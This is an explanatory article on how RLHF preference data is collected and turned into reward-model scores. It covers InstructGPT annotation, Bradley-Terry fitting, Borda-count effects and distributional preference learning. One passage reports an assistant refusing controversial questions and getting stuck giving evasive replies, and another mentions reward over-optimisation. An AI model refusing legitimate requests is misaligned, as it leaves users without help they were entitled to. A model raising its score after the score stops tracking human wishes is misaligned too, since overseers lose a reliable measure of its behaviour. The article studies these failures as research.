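# Why reward models favour a single answer: InstructGPT-style preference data and pluralistic alignment

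## From human comparisons to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. People compare answers to the same request, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Models trained this way often keep giving the same answer to requests that have many good ones, which researchers call mode collapse.

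Take the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" and two possible replies:

- Joke A: Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!
- Joke B: Espresso may not solve all your problems, but it's a good shot.

Suppose that 100 people read jokes A and B. Sixty prefer A, forty prefer B, and nearly all of them would accept either as a good reply. These numbers are invented, but the jokes come from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shows a chat model telling joke A all five times it received this request. A model that answered in proportion to the votes would have told joke B about twice. When asked for five jokes with a probability for each, the model gave joke B and four others, none of them joke A, so it was still able to tell other jokes.

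### The steps of the training

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Given a prompt, it continues as such text plausibly might. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, began with George W. Bush and then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training that included RLHF, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Asked for a coffee joke, a pretrained model might tell one, list ten, or continue as if the request were the first line of a forum thread.

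The developers next fine-tune the model to imitate demonstrations, which are good answers that people have written to a sample of requests. This teaches it the form of a helpful reply. Imitation pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, so if one writer offers joke A and another offers joke B, the model learns to tell both. It also learns from the weak demonstrations. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as one reason to look for a better objective. Another is that imitation makes no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym.

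Comparisons supply the missing information about which answers are better. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and annotators mark the one they prefer. Annotators are people the developers pay to compare or rate answers, and OpenAI's papers call them "labelers". Each record in the resulting preference data usually contains the request, the preferred answer and the rejected one. It leaves out how strong the preference was, so an annotator who finds answer A slightly funnier produces the same record as one who cannot stand answer B.

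Asking people to judge every answer during training would be far too expensive, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for any request and answer. The developers adjust it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores expresses how likely annotators are to prefer one answer to the other. From the 100 readers, a reward model should learn to score A a little above B. It does not learn a score above which a joke is good enough, because the objective "only asks the reward model to rank pairs correctly" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

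The developers then train the language model against these scores. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to look at the answers at this stage. If training used only the score, the surest way to get a high average would be to give the same top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution of answers moves away from that of the reference model, the model this stage starts from. They choose how much weight to give the penalty.

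According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty deters the model from "collapsing to a single mode" and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same steps to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with the model that had learned from demonstrations as the reference model. They added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the model keeps raising its score after the score has stopped tracking what people want. The model these steps produce is called the tuned model.

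The method is older than chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward function to their choices. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the wide mix of requests that customers sent to OpenAI.

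Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of training among several, concerned largely with style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning handles tasks whose results a program can check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, puts RLHF last of eight stages, after mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use. RLHF is used there to improve open-ended quality, for which no hard check exists. Writing a joke about coffee is a task of this kind, and so is giving most advice. Much of RLHF training therefore deals with requests that have several good answers.

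### Four answers that can all pass for the favourite

Saying that a tuned model tells joke A "because people prefer it" conflates four answers, which may or may not be the same joke.

One is the answer that most annotators choose, which here is joke A, by sixty to forty. This reflects people's preferences only among the answers they saw, so they could not have chosen a better joke that was left out.

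The top-scored answer is the one that the reward model scores highest out of all possible replies. The reward model learned from comparisons on thousands of requests, possibly none of them about coffee, and it applies whatever pattern it found to new requests. If annotators liked warm, slightly longer replies to other requests, the top-scored answer might be joke B with a friendly sentence in front of it.

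Scoring every possible reply is feasible when replies are one word long, though not when they are as long as a joke. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten openly available reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply, about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others. One reward model ranked "LOVE" first. Another, from the same developer, ranked "freedom" first and "LOVE" fourth. If there is a single human favourite behind these scores, at least one of the two models failed to rank it first.

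The answer most probable under the reference model depends on the text and demonstrations the model learned from, not on votes or scores. It might be a third joke, C, that cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself, because jokes like it are common. Probability is a weak guide to quality. Korbak (2024) notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

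The modal answer, the one the tuned model gives most often, depends on both the reward model's scores and the reference model. Suppose the reference model tells joke C far more often than joke A, but the reward model scores A slightly higher. C can remain the most frequent joke under a heavy KL penalty, while A becomes the most frequent under a light one. Christian and colleagues found a similar gap between reward models and fine-tuned models when they looked at the words to which fine-tuned models gave the highest probability as a reply to their question. These were common openers such as "The" and "A", though the researchers acknowledge that another wording of the question might have given answers closer to those of the reward models.

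The most common answer need not be the only one, either. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 replies, 604 compared time to a river. Some of those also offered other comparisons, and a long tail of replies mentioned sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. These counts don't show whether annotators like river metaphors, whether a reward model scores them highly, or whether the pretrained models already used them often.

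### Preferred and acceptable

An acceptable answer is one that a person would consider a good reply, even if it is not their favourite. In the coffee example, people prefer joke A by sixty to forty, but almost everyone accepts both jokes. A model that only tells joke A therefore leaves almost nobody dissatisfied. Little is lost on a single request, but more is lost when one person asks for a new joke every morning, or when thousands of people ask and all get the same one.

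Comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but mostly not whether they find either acceptable. The early experiments came closer to recording acceptance. In Christiano and colleagues' work, people comparing two clips could mark them as equally good, and the reward function then learned from an even split between them. They could also decline to compare the clips, in which case the pair was left out of the data. According to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), earlier preference datasets contain no ties. It models annotators as choosing at random when they find two answers equally good, which would make a random choice look the same in the data as a firm judgement.

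There is some direct evidence that preference and acceptance diverge in practice. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each of several hundred pairs of answers to open-ended requests. Annotators often disagreed about which answer was better, yet the average ratings of different answers were often similar, which Jiang and colleagues take to mean that several answers can be equally good. They found that reward models matched human ratings less well when answers were close in quality or annotators disagreed.

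How much this matters depends on the kind of question. If someone asks what year people first landed on the Moon, annotators who know the answer will agree on 1969 because it is correct, and a model should give that answer every time. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, saying that a question had no one answer when the context made one fairly clear. They suspected this was partly because they had instructed annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

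Even careful annotators often agree only to a limited extent about humour. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper on generating jokes under constraints, cites an agreement figure of about 0.49 for data on puns, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It concludes that the supposedly correct labels are better seen as samples from a distribution of preferences. On this view, a sixty-to-forty split between two jokes is itself the finding, because there is no fact about which joke is funnier for more annotators to uncover.

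Advice is different again, because the best reply varies with who is asking. Whether to take a job in another city depends on family, money and temperament, and an annotator who compares two replies sees none of that. On contested moral questions, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, people disagree about values, and a majority among the annotators does not settle the matter for everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

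Requests with many good answers are common. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort short English requests from a log of real chatbot conversations, and found 26,070 that allow several valid answers and 8,817 that allow one, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio is rough because a language model did the sorting, but it would have to be badly wrong for such requests to be rare.

### Where the other answers could drop out

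Nearly everyone finds joke B acceptable at the outset, but in the illustration from Zhang and colleagues it is missing from all five replies at the end. It could have dropped out at several points. The comparison reduces "both are fine, A by a little" to "A beats B". The reward model turns many such records into one number per joke, and may add its own biases. Training against that score can then turn a small gap into a large one, depending on the weight of the KL penalty. Joke A may also have already been the most probable joke under the reference model, in which case the annotators' sixty votes may have had little effect on the outcome.

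It is a separate question whether losing the other acceptable answers is a fault. Korbak argues that nobody would want a language model that produced only the best answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one answer truly were the best. Korbak grants that there is a case for the opposite view in translation and summarisation, where a user may care only about the single best output. Asking for a date is like those tasks, but asking for a joke, personal advice or a view on a moral dispute is not. The questions are therefore at which step the other acceptable answers disappear, and for which requests this does harm.

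## How the InstructGPT comparisons were collected in 2022

### From a customer's request to a ranking

Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, who typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. An early version of InstructGPT answered them, and a recurring notice told customers that OpenAI could train on what they wrote. Ouyang and colleagues excluded prompts sent through customers' finished products, removed near-duplicates and prompts with personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. Annotators wrote the rest of the prompts, because few customers were sending GPT-3 plain instructions at the start of the project.

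The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, about 80% of them from customers. Annotators sorted the customers' prompts by type. Open-ended generation (45.6%) and brainstorming (11.2%) made up about 57%, while question answering and classification, where an answer is more often simply right or wrong, made up about 18%. The researchers' examples include a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal (generation) and "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" (brainstorming).

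Annotators also marked about 8% of the prompts as ambiguous. This figure measures something different from the 57%, because a prompt can be clear and still have many good answers. The career request is one example, and the annotators had no tag for that quality. The closest tag, for prompts that ask for opinionated content, covered 7.7% of the training set. The tags changed during the project, so not every prompt could have received every tag.

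For the career request, OpenAI's models would write between four and nine answers. Most answers in the data came from models fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. One annotator then read all the answers. The annotator was not the customer and knew nothing about the person asking, who might have been a nurse or a lawyer. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and they acknowledge that annotators could guess wrong.

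The annotator first scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and ticked a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer ignored the instruction or made something up. On the last screen, the annotator ranked all the answers from best to worst. The scores roughly show which answers the annotator found acceptable. If two lists of career ideas both got a 6, the annotator presumably thought both were good replies. But the reward model learned only from the ranking.

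### From a ranking to training pairs

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 prompts give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers removed some pairs before training.

Annotators could give two answers the same rank, and OpenAI encouraged this when the answers seemed similar in quality. According to the InstructGPT paper's supplement, the researchers dropped these ties from the reward model's data.

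Suppose the model wrote four answers to the career request: a practical list, a reflective list, a vague list, and one that stops after three ideas. The annotator ties the practical and reflective lists for first place and ranks the vague one above the short one. The tied pair is dropped, and the other five pairs go into training. The reward model can still learn from them to score both tied lists above the other two. But the annotator's judgement that the tied lists are equally good is lost, and no other record for this prompt would correct the reward model if it scored one of them well above the other because of its length, for example. If the annotator had seen only those two lists, the prompt would have contributed no training pairs.

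A lack of ties in a preference dataset is therefore weak evidence that annotators always had a favourite, since they may have said they had none.

The remaining pairs are also less varied than their number suggests. All 36 pairs from a nine-answer prompt come from one person's ordering. If four of the answers are brisk and five are gentle, an annotator who always prefers the brisk ones produces 20 pairs in which brisk beats gentle. This became a problem when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. The reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. The researchers solved this by having the model process all the pairs from one prompt together.

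### Where the design favoured agreement

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies annotators. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked several answers to customers' prompts, wrote replies to delicate requests, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own. They looked for roughly 75% agreement on each, but treated this as a soft cutoff and made the final choice by judgement.

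OpenAI's screening test was mainly meant to find people who would notice harmful content and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. But the ranking part measured how closely a candidate's preferences matched the researchers'. A candidate who consistently liked plainer or stranger answers than the researchers did would have lost marks, as a careless one would. The required level of agreement was also high. It was about the same as the 73% at which researchers had agreed with one another in the earlier summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, although that was a different task.

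The researchers gave the annotators detailed instructions, revised the instructions as the project went on, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly to make this contact easier. Nineteen annotators answered a demographic survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi, and 17% were American.

For close calls in the final evaluation of the models, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators, as a rule of thumb, to imagine that a helpful customer-service worker had sent them each answer and to favour the one they would be happier to get. This test suits a reply about a cancelled subscription better than a story, since few people want from a story what they want from customer service. Annotators put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, but helpfulness first in the training comparisons.

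Annotators skipped prompts where the task was very unclear, and the researchers generally told them to skip those they lacked the expertise to judge. This was sensible because a ranking by someone who does not understand the request is close to random. Skipping also removed cases in which annotators would have guessed differently about what the user meant.

Finally, Ouyang and colleagues list among the limitations of their work that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons". They add that labelling examples several times could help to identify where contractors disagree, and so where one model is unlikely to suit all of them. Using one annotator per comparison hides most of this disagreement. If 60 in 100 people would choose the first answer in one pair and 99 in 100 would choose the first answer in another, a single annotator's label will usually be the same for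 both pairs.

The effect of the screening is uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same two suppliers, did not screen them, and used none of their judgements for training. These held-out annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators who produced the training data. The gap is larger than the margins of error, and if screening had produced the agreement, one would expect the screened group to agree more. The held-out group may have judged easier comparisons. If not, shared instructions and ordinary overlap in taste are more likely explanations for the agreement than screening. In a related result, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the annotators with lower agreement rates did not improve their reward model.

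### What 73% agreement can and cannot show

Ouyang and colleagues call these agreement rates quite high given how complex the task is. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 72.6% is well above chance, but trained annotators still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. In the coffee joke example, where 60 readers in 100 prefer joke A, two readers picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

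To test whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular annotators, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators it had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of held-out annotators. The researchers take the small drop as evidence that the reward model generalises to other people. But all five groups came from the same pool of annotators working for the same researchers, so the result doesn't show how well the reward model would predict the choices of people outside that pool.

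Since annotators agree with each other 72.6% of the time and the reward model predicts 72.4% of their choices, it is tempting to conclude that the model has learned everything there is to learn and that the rest is noise. Neither part follows. A reward model gives every answer one score, whoever is asking, so the best it can do on any pair is to side with the majority. How often that succeeds depends on how the disagreement is spread. Here are two invented cases that give the same agreement rate:

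| How annotators divide | How often two annotators agree | Best accuracy a reward model could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 84 to 16 on every pair | about 73% | 84% |
| Unanimous on 45% of pairs, evenly split on the others | about 73% | about 73% |

A reward model with 72.4% accuracy would still have a lot to learn if the first row were true, but would already be almost perfect if the second were. We cannot tell from the agreement rate alone which row is closer to the truth.

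Even if the second row were true, we would not know why annotators split evenly on more than half the pairs. They might be tired and clicking almost at random, which would call for better quality control. Or half of them might consistently prefer brisk advice and half gentle advice, a difference that a model for many users should account for. When each pair has only one annotator, the records look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would take several annotators for each pair, and some pairs that the same person judges twice.

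Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement rose from 72% to 77% when they used the most common choice of three annotators instead of one person's choice. A majority vote cancels out individual slips, but it also overrules a minority with a consistent preference, so either effect could explain part of the gain.

The same paper has an example in which the disagreement looks real. A woman had written on Reddit that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14, and that she was struggling to organise her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but said that she doubted whether to try on dresses, which she had not quite said. The other was entirely accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers picked this case from ten on which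 annotators had disagreed, to show a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements occur. But the split could have arisen without any annotator being careless. A dataset with one annotator per comparison would have recorded a preference for only one of the summaries.

### Anthropic's comparisons from the same year

OpenAI did not publish the InstructGPT comparisons. In the NeurIPS checklist for their paper, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. Research on what such data contains therefore relies on similar datasets, especially one from the AI company Anthropic, which *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audits. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes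 how Anthropic collected that dataset. The company made the helpfulness part public.

Anthropic's annotators held conversations with a model, usually for about four rounds. In each round they wrote a message, saw two possible replies, chose the better one, and continued from it. The person who judged the answer had therefore also asked the question, unlike in most of the InstructGPT data. The helpfulness data contained about 118,000 comparisons. A separate set of about 44,000 came from annotators who tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two replies.

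Anthropic did much less than OpenAI to standardise its annotators' judgments. Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They selected annotators by reviewing samples of their writing and keeping those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, rather than by measuring how often they agreed with anyone. But early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

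Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the annotators' on about 320 examples. The two matched only about 63% of the time, which they call poor. OpenAI's 72.6% is a different measure, because it compares annotators with each other. The closest equivalent is the 77% agreement between annotators and researchers that Stiennon and colleagues found. Bai and colleagues suspected that their examples were unusually hard, so the true gap may be smaller.

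Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. Annotators often preferred replies with broken web links, although the instructions warned them that the model invented websites. But Bai and colleagues also found a reason to distrust agreement as a measure of quality. They tried having annotators review each other's conversations, and those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two replies in a more sophisticated conversation. Keeping only the annotators with the highest scores might have excluded the people who asked the most interesting questions.

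Anthropic handled ties differently from OpenAI, but its public data also has few traces of the cases in which an annotator saw little difference in quality between two replies. Annotators chose from a row of buttons that ran from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no button for a tie. They were instructed to choose a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues then left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference and counted all the others equally.

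The comparisons on harmful requests also encouraged repetition, because an evasive reply is rarely the more harmful of two and so tended to win. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from Anthropic, reports that the company's assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. It attributes this to annotators rewarding evasiveness. In the paper's examples, the tuned model was asked why liberals are so stupid, how to get rid of homeless people, and what its main fetish is, and each time it replied that it was sorry and did not understand. Annotators did not need to think this was a good answer, only to prefer it to the alternative in enough comparisons.

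### How companies collect preferences in 2025 and 2026

Lambert calls collecting human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA and include *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers a range of tasks and languages.

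Companies now usually buy comparisons from specialist vendors. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases, and Lambert names OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions as a popular model. They spend the first weeks on calibration and expect to throw away more of the early batches than later ones. Much of this is ordinary quality control, but it also teaches a new group of annotators to share one standard, as OpenAI's chat room did in 2022.

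Developers prefer comparisons between answers from their own recent models, because a reward model works better on the kind of answer it was trained on. In 2022, Bai and colleagues gave annotators updated models roughly every week, and Meta collected data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. One drawback is that if the current model tends to give one kind of answer to a request that has many good ones, annotators will see few of the others. Lambert shows an example where ChatGPT offered a user two replies with very similar content. OpenAI would have learned little from either choice about what else the user might have liked.

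A common scale for recording preferences has five points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Others have an even number of points, so they don't allow ties. Whatever the scale, developers mostly train on which answer won. Some chat products also let users rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is closer to recording whether the user accepts the answer, since they don't have to compare it with another. Some training methods use these ratings directly, but Lambert lists them among the less explored alternatives.

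It is also unsettled whether the person who writes a prompt should compare the answers, a question Lambert repeats from John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers. Prompt writers may reward flattery in replies to their own questions, but anyone else, as in most of the InstructGPT data, has to guess what the writer wanted.

Preference judgements increasingly come from models instead of people. *Constitutional AI* replaced all human judgements of harm with a model's feedback when training an assistant. Lambert writes that many new teams now skip human data because of its cost and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. It is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

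## How the reward model turns many judgements into one score

The reward model has to turn comparisons by people or other models into one number for each answer. Developers usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items compared in pairs.

### The formula and the InstructGPT loss

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator chooses A over B is:

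`P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))`

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A's score is 1 higher, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, 95%.

The formula follows from assuming that every answer has a true quality, that annotators perceive this quality with some random error, and that they pick whichever answer looks better. The errors follow the same distribution for every answer and every annotator. Under these assumptions, annotators disagree only by chance, not because their tastes differ.

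Ouyang and colleagues fitted InstructGPT's reward model by making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

`loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]`

- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that the annotator ranked higher (the winner) and y_l the one ranked lower (the loser).
- r_θ(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer y, and θ stands for all the model's adjustable parameters.
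- E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset, and log is the natural logarithm.
- K is the number of answers the annotator ranked, and C(K,2) is the number of pairs among them.

The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the annotator's choice. For a single comparison, it is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

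### What a sixty-to-forty split becomes

Suppose each of the 100 readers of the coffee jokes contributes one comparison, and let d be joke A's score minus joke B's. The average loss is then −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d). The 60 votes for A push d up and the 40 votes for B push it down. These effects balance when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

At that gap the average loss is 0.673. It would be 0.693 if the reward model scored the jokes equally and 0.927 if it put A ahead by 2. With many votes on the same pair, exaggerating A's lead that much therefore raises the average loss more than ignoring it. A 99-to-1 split gives a gap of 4.6, more than ten times as large, so the size of the gap can distinguish a near-tie from a landslide.

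A reward gap of 0.41, like an agreement rate, doesn't show who preferred which joke. The gap is the same whether 60 people always prefer joke A and 40 always prefer joke B, or each of the 100 people picks A six times out of ten.

The gap between two scores also leaves out whether the losing joke was acceptable. Two jokes that everyone enjoys get the same gap as two that everyone finds painful if readers split sixty to forty on both pairs. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding 5 to every answer's score changes none of its predictions. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores before reinforcement learning so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. A score of zero therefore marked a typical demonstration, not a threshold for a good answer.

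### When one annotator does the ranking

In the InstructGPT data, most comparisons had only one annotator, so the record for a coffee-joke prompt would be that A beat B. With no votes for B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. If the reward model could set the scores for each prompt independently, training would push them apart without limit.

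In practice it can't, because the same parameters produce the scores for thousands of prompts. Suppose 100 customers ask for a joke in slightly different words, and a different annotator judges each case. Sixty annotators choose the mugging pun and forty the gentler one, so their disagreement appears in the data only as inconsistent choices on similar prompts. Unless something in the prompts or the jokes lets the reward model tell these cases apart, its best option is again a gap of 0.41.

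This should work better for common kinds of request than for rare ones, which may have no similar prompt with the opposite judgement. It also fails if the reward model overfits by memorising individual comparisons, a problem OpenAI's researchers had to work around.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

The majority's choice always gets the higher score when there are only two answers, but it may not get the highest when there are three. Suppose we add joke C, about cold brew taking a gap year, and 60 of 100 annotators rank the jokes A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Most annotators put A first, and it beats each of the other jokes by 60 to 40, but everyone prefers B to C. Counting wins across all pairs therefore puts B first, with 40 + 100 = 140 wins to A's 60 + 60 = 120 and C's 40.

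A Bradley-Terry fit on all three pairs puts B about 0.31 above A, and C about 1.24 below A. These scores imply the following choices:

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first joke | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores predict the wrong number of wins in every pair, and in the first pair they predict the wrong joke to win more often. But they reproduce each joke's total wins. A's predicted wins are 42 + 78 = 120, its actual total, and the totals for B and C also match. They match because the best scores are the ones that make each joke's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so a joke with more total wins gets a higher score.

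Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define an answer's Borda count, named after a long-established voting rule, as the average probability that annotators prefer it to the other answers, and show that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequence with five people and three colours, in the same proportions as the jokes. Three of the five like blue best, but red gets the top score.

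The theorem assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly at random, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly.

The choice of pairs can change which answer scores highest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of scores matches the data, the fit finds the closest match and gives more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often. In the joke example, A returns to the top if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either joke with C. A would also be on top without joke C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that adding similar options can change the winner under the Borda rule. Answers sampled from one model are often similar, so the result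 may depend on which near-copies the model happened to write.

A reward model also usually cannot give each answer an arbitrary score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that a reward function computed as a weighted sum of an answer's features cannot always reproduce the Borda order. It can rank one answer below another even when a majority prefers the first and annotators compare all pairs equally often.

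*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) identifies an exception. If each comparison has at most one label, and one answer beats all the others in the data, the fit gives that answer the top score. When every pair has a label, this follows because that answer has won all its comparisons and every other answer has lost at least one. The paper offers this result as a reason RLHF works better in practice than voting theory suggests.

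But the winner in the data need not be the majority's favourite. If a different annotator, picked at random, labels each of the three joke pairs, A beats both rivals only 36% of the time and B does so 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle with no overall winner. If one annotator ranks all three jokes, as at OpenAI, A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%. Over many similar prompts, though, the totals should again favour B.

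B may be a reasonable choice for a model that can give only one answer, since no annotator ranks it last, while 40 rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the Borda rule as favouring options that many people find acceptable as a second choice, sometimes at the expense of what a majority strongly wants. But we can't tell from the comparisons whether this compromise was needed. If the 40 who rank A last still enjoy it, giving everyone A would have pleased most people and put off no one.

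Strength of preference can matter more with advice than with jokes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students, most of them well off, apply to college. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but the minority may lose the means to pay for college. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, because comparisons don't record how strong each preference was.

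### Preferences that go in a circle

Sometimes a group's preferences form a cycle. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer the first of three answers to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Three equal groups with different but sensible rankings can produce this pattern. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses it to show the limits of a single score. To match each preference, the reward model would need a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model would predict an even split on every pair, just as it would if no annotator cared which answer they got.

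Dong and colleagues also study which differences between answers the reward model can detect. The model first converts an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes the score from that list. Two answers with the same representation get the same score, whatever people think of them. A richer representation separates such answers, but it also reveals more circular preferences, which no score can fit. The researchers prove that the reward model's avoidable error is the sum of the errors from these two effects.

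They tested this on synthetic data and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. As they made the representation richer, the first kind of error fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest in the middle. A larger reward model alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of disagreement between people.

### Giving each answer a spread as well as a score

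Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed replacing the single score with a distribution of scores. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the mean-and-variance model, each answer gets an average score and a spread, and the probability of preferring A to B is

`P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )`

where μ is the average, s is the spread (the standard deviation), and Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution, or bell curve. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of possible scores, so the distribution can have any shape.

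The spread is enough to fit the preferences among the three jokes. If A has an average of 0.25 and a spread of 1, while B and C have averages of 0 and −0.01 and spreads of 0.001, the formula predicts about 60% for A over B, about 60% for A over C and nearly 100% for B over C, which match the real shares. A's wide spread reflects people's disagreement about it. The best joke still depends on how the developers compare the distributions. A has the highest average, but if they use a score near the bottom of each distribution, B comes first and A last.

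The researchers first tried the method on an artificial problem in which the value of some options depended on a hidden coin flip. An ordinary fit followed the Borda count and departed from the true average value, while the new models gave wide distributions to the options that the coin affected. The researchers then mixed Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons in equal parts, without marking which set each came from. In the mean-and-variance model, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harm data alone, but only 53% on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture indicated that something outside the answers was affecting the choices.

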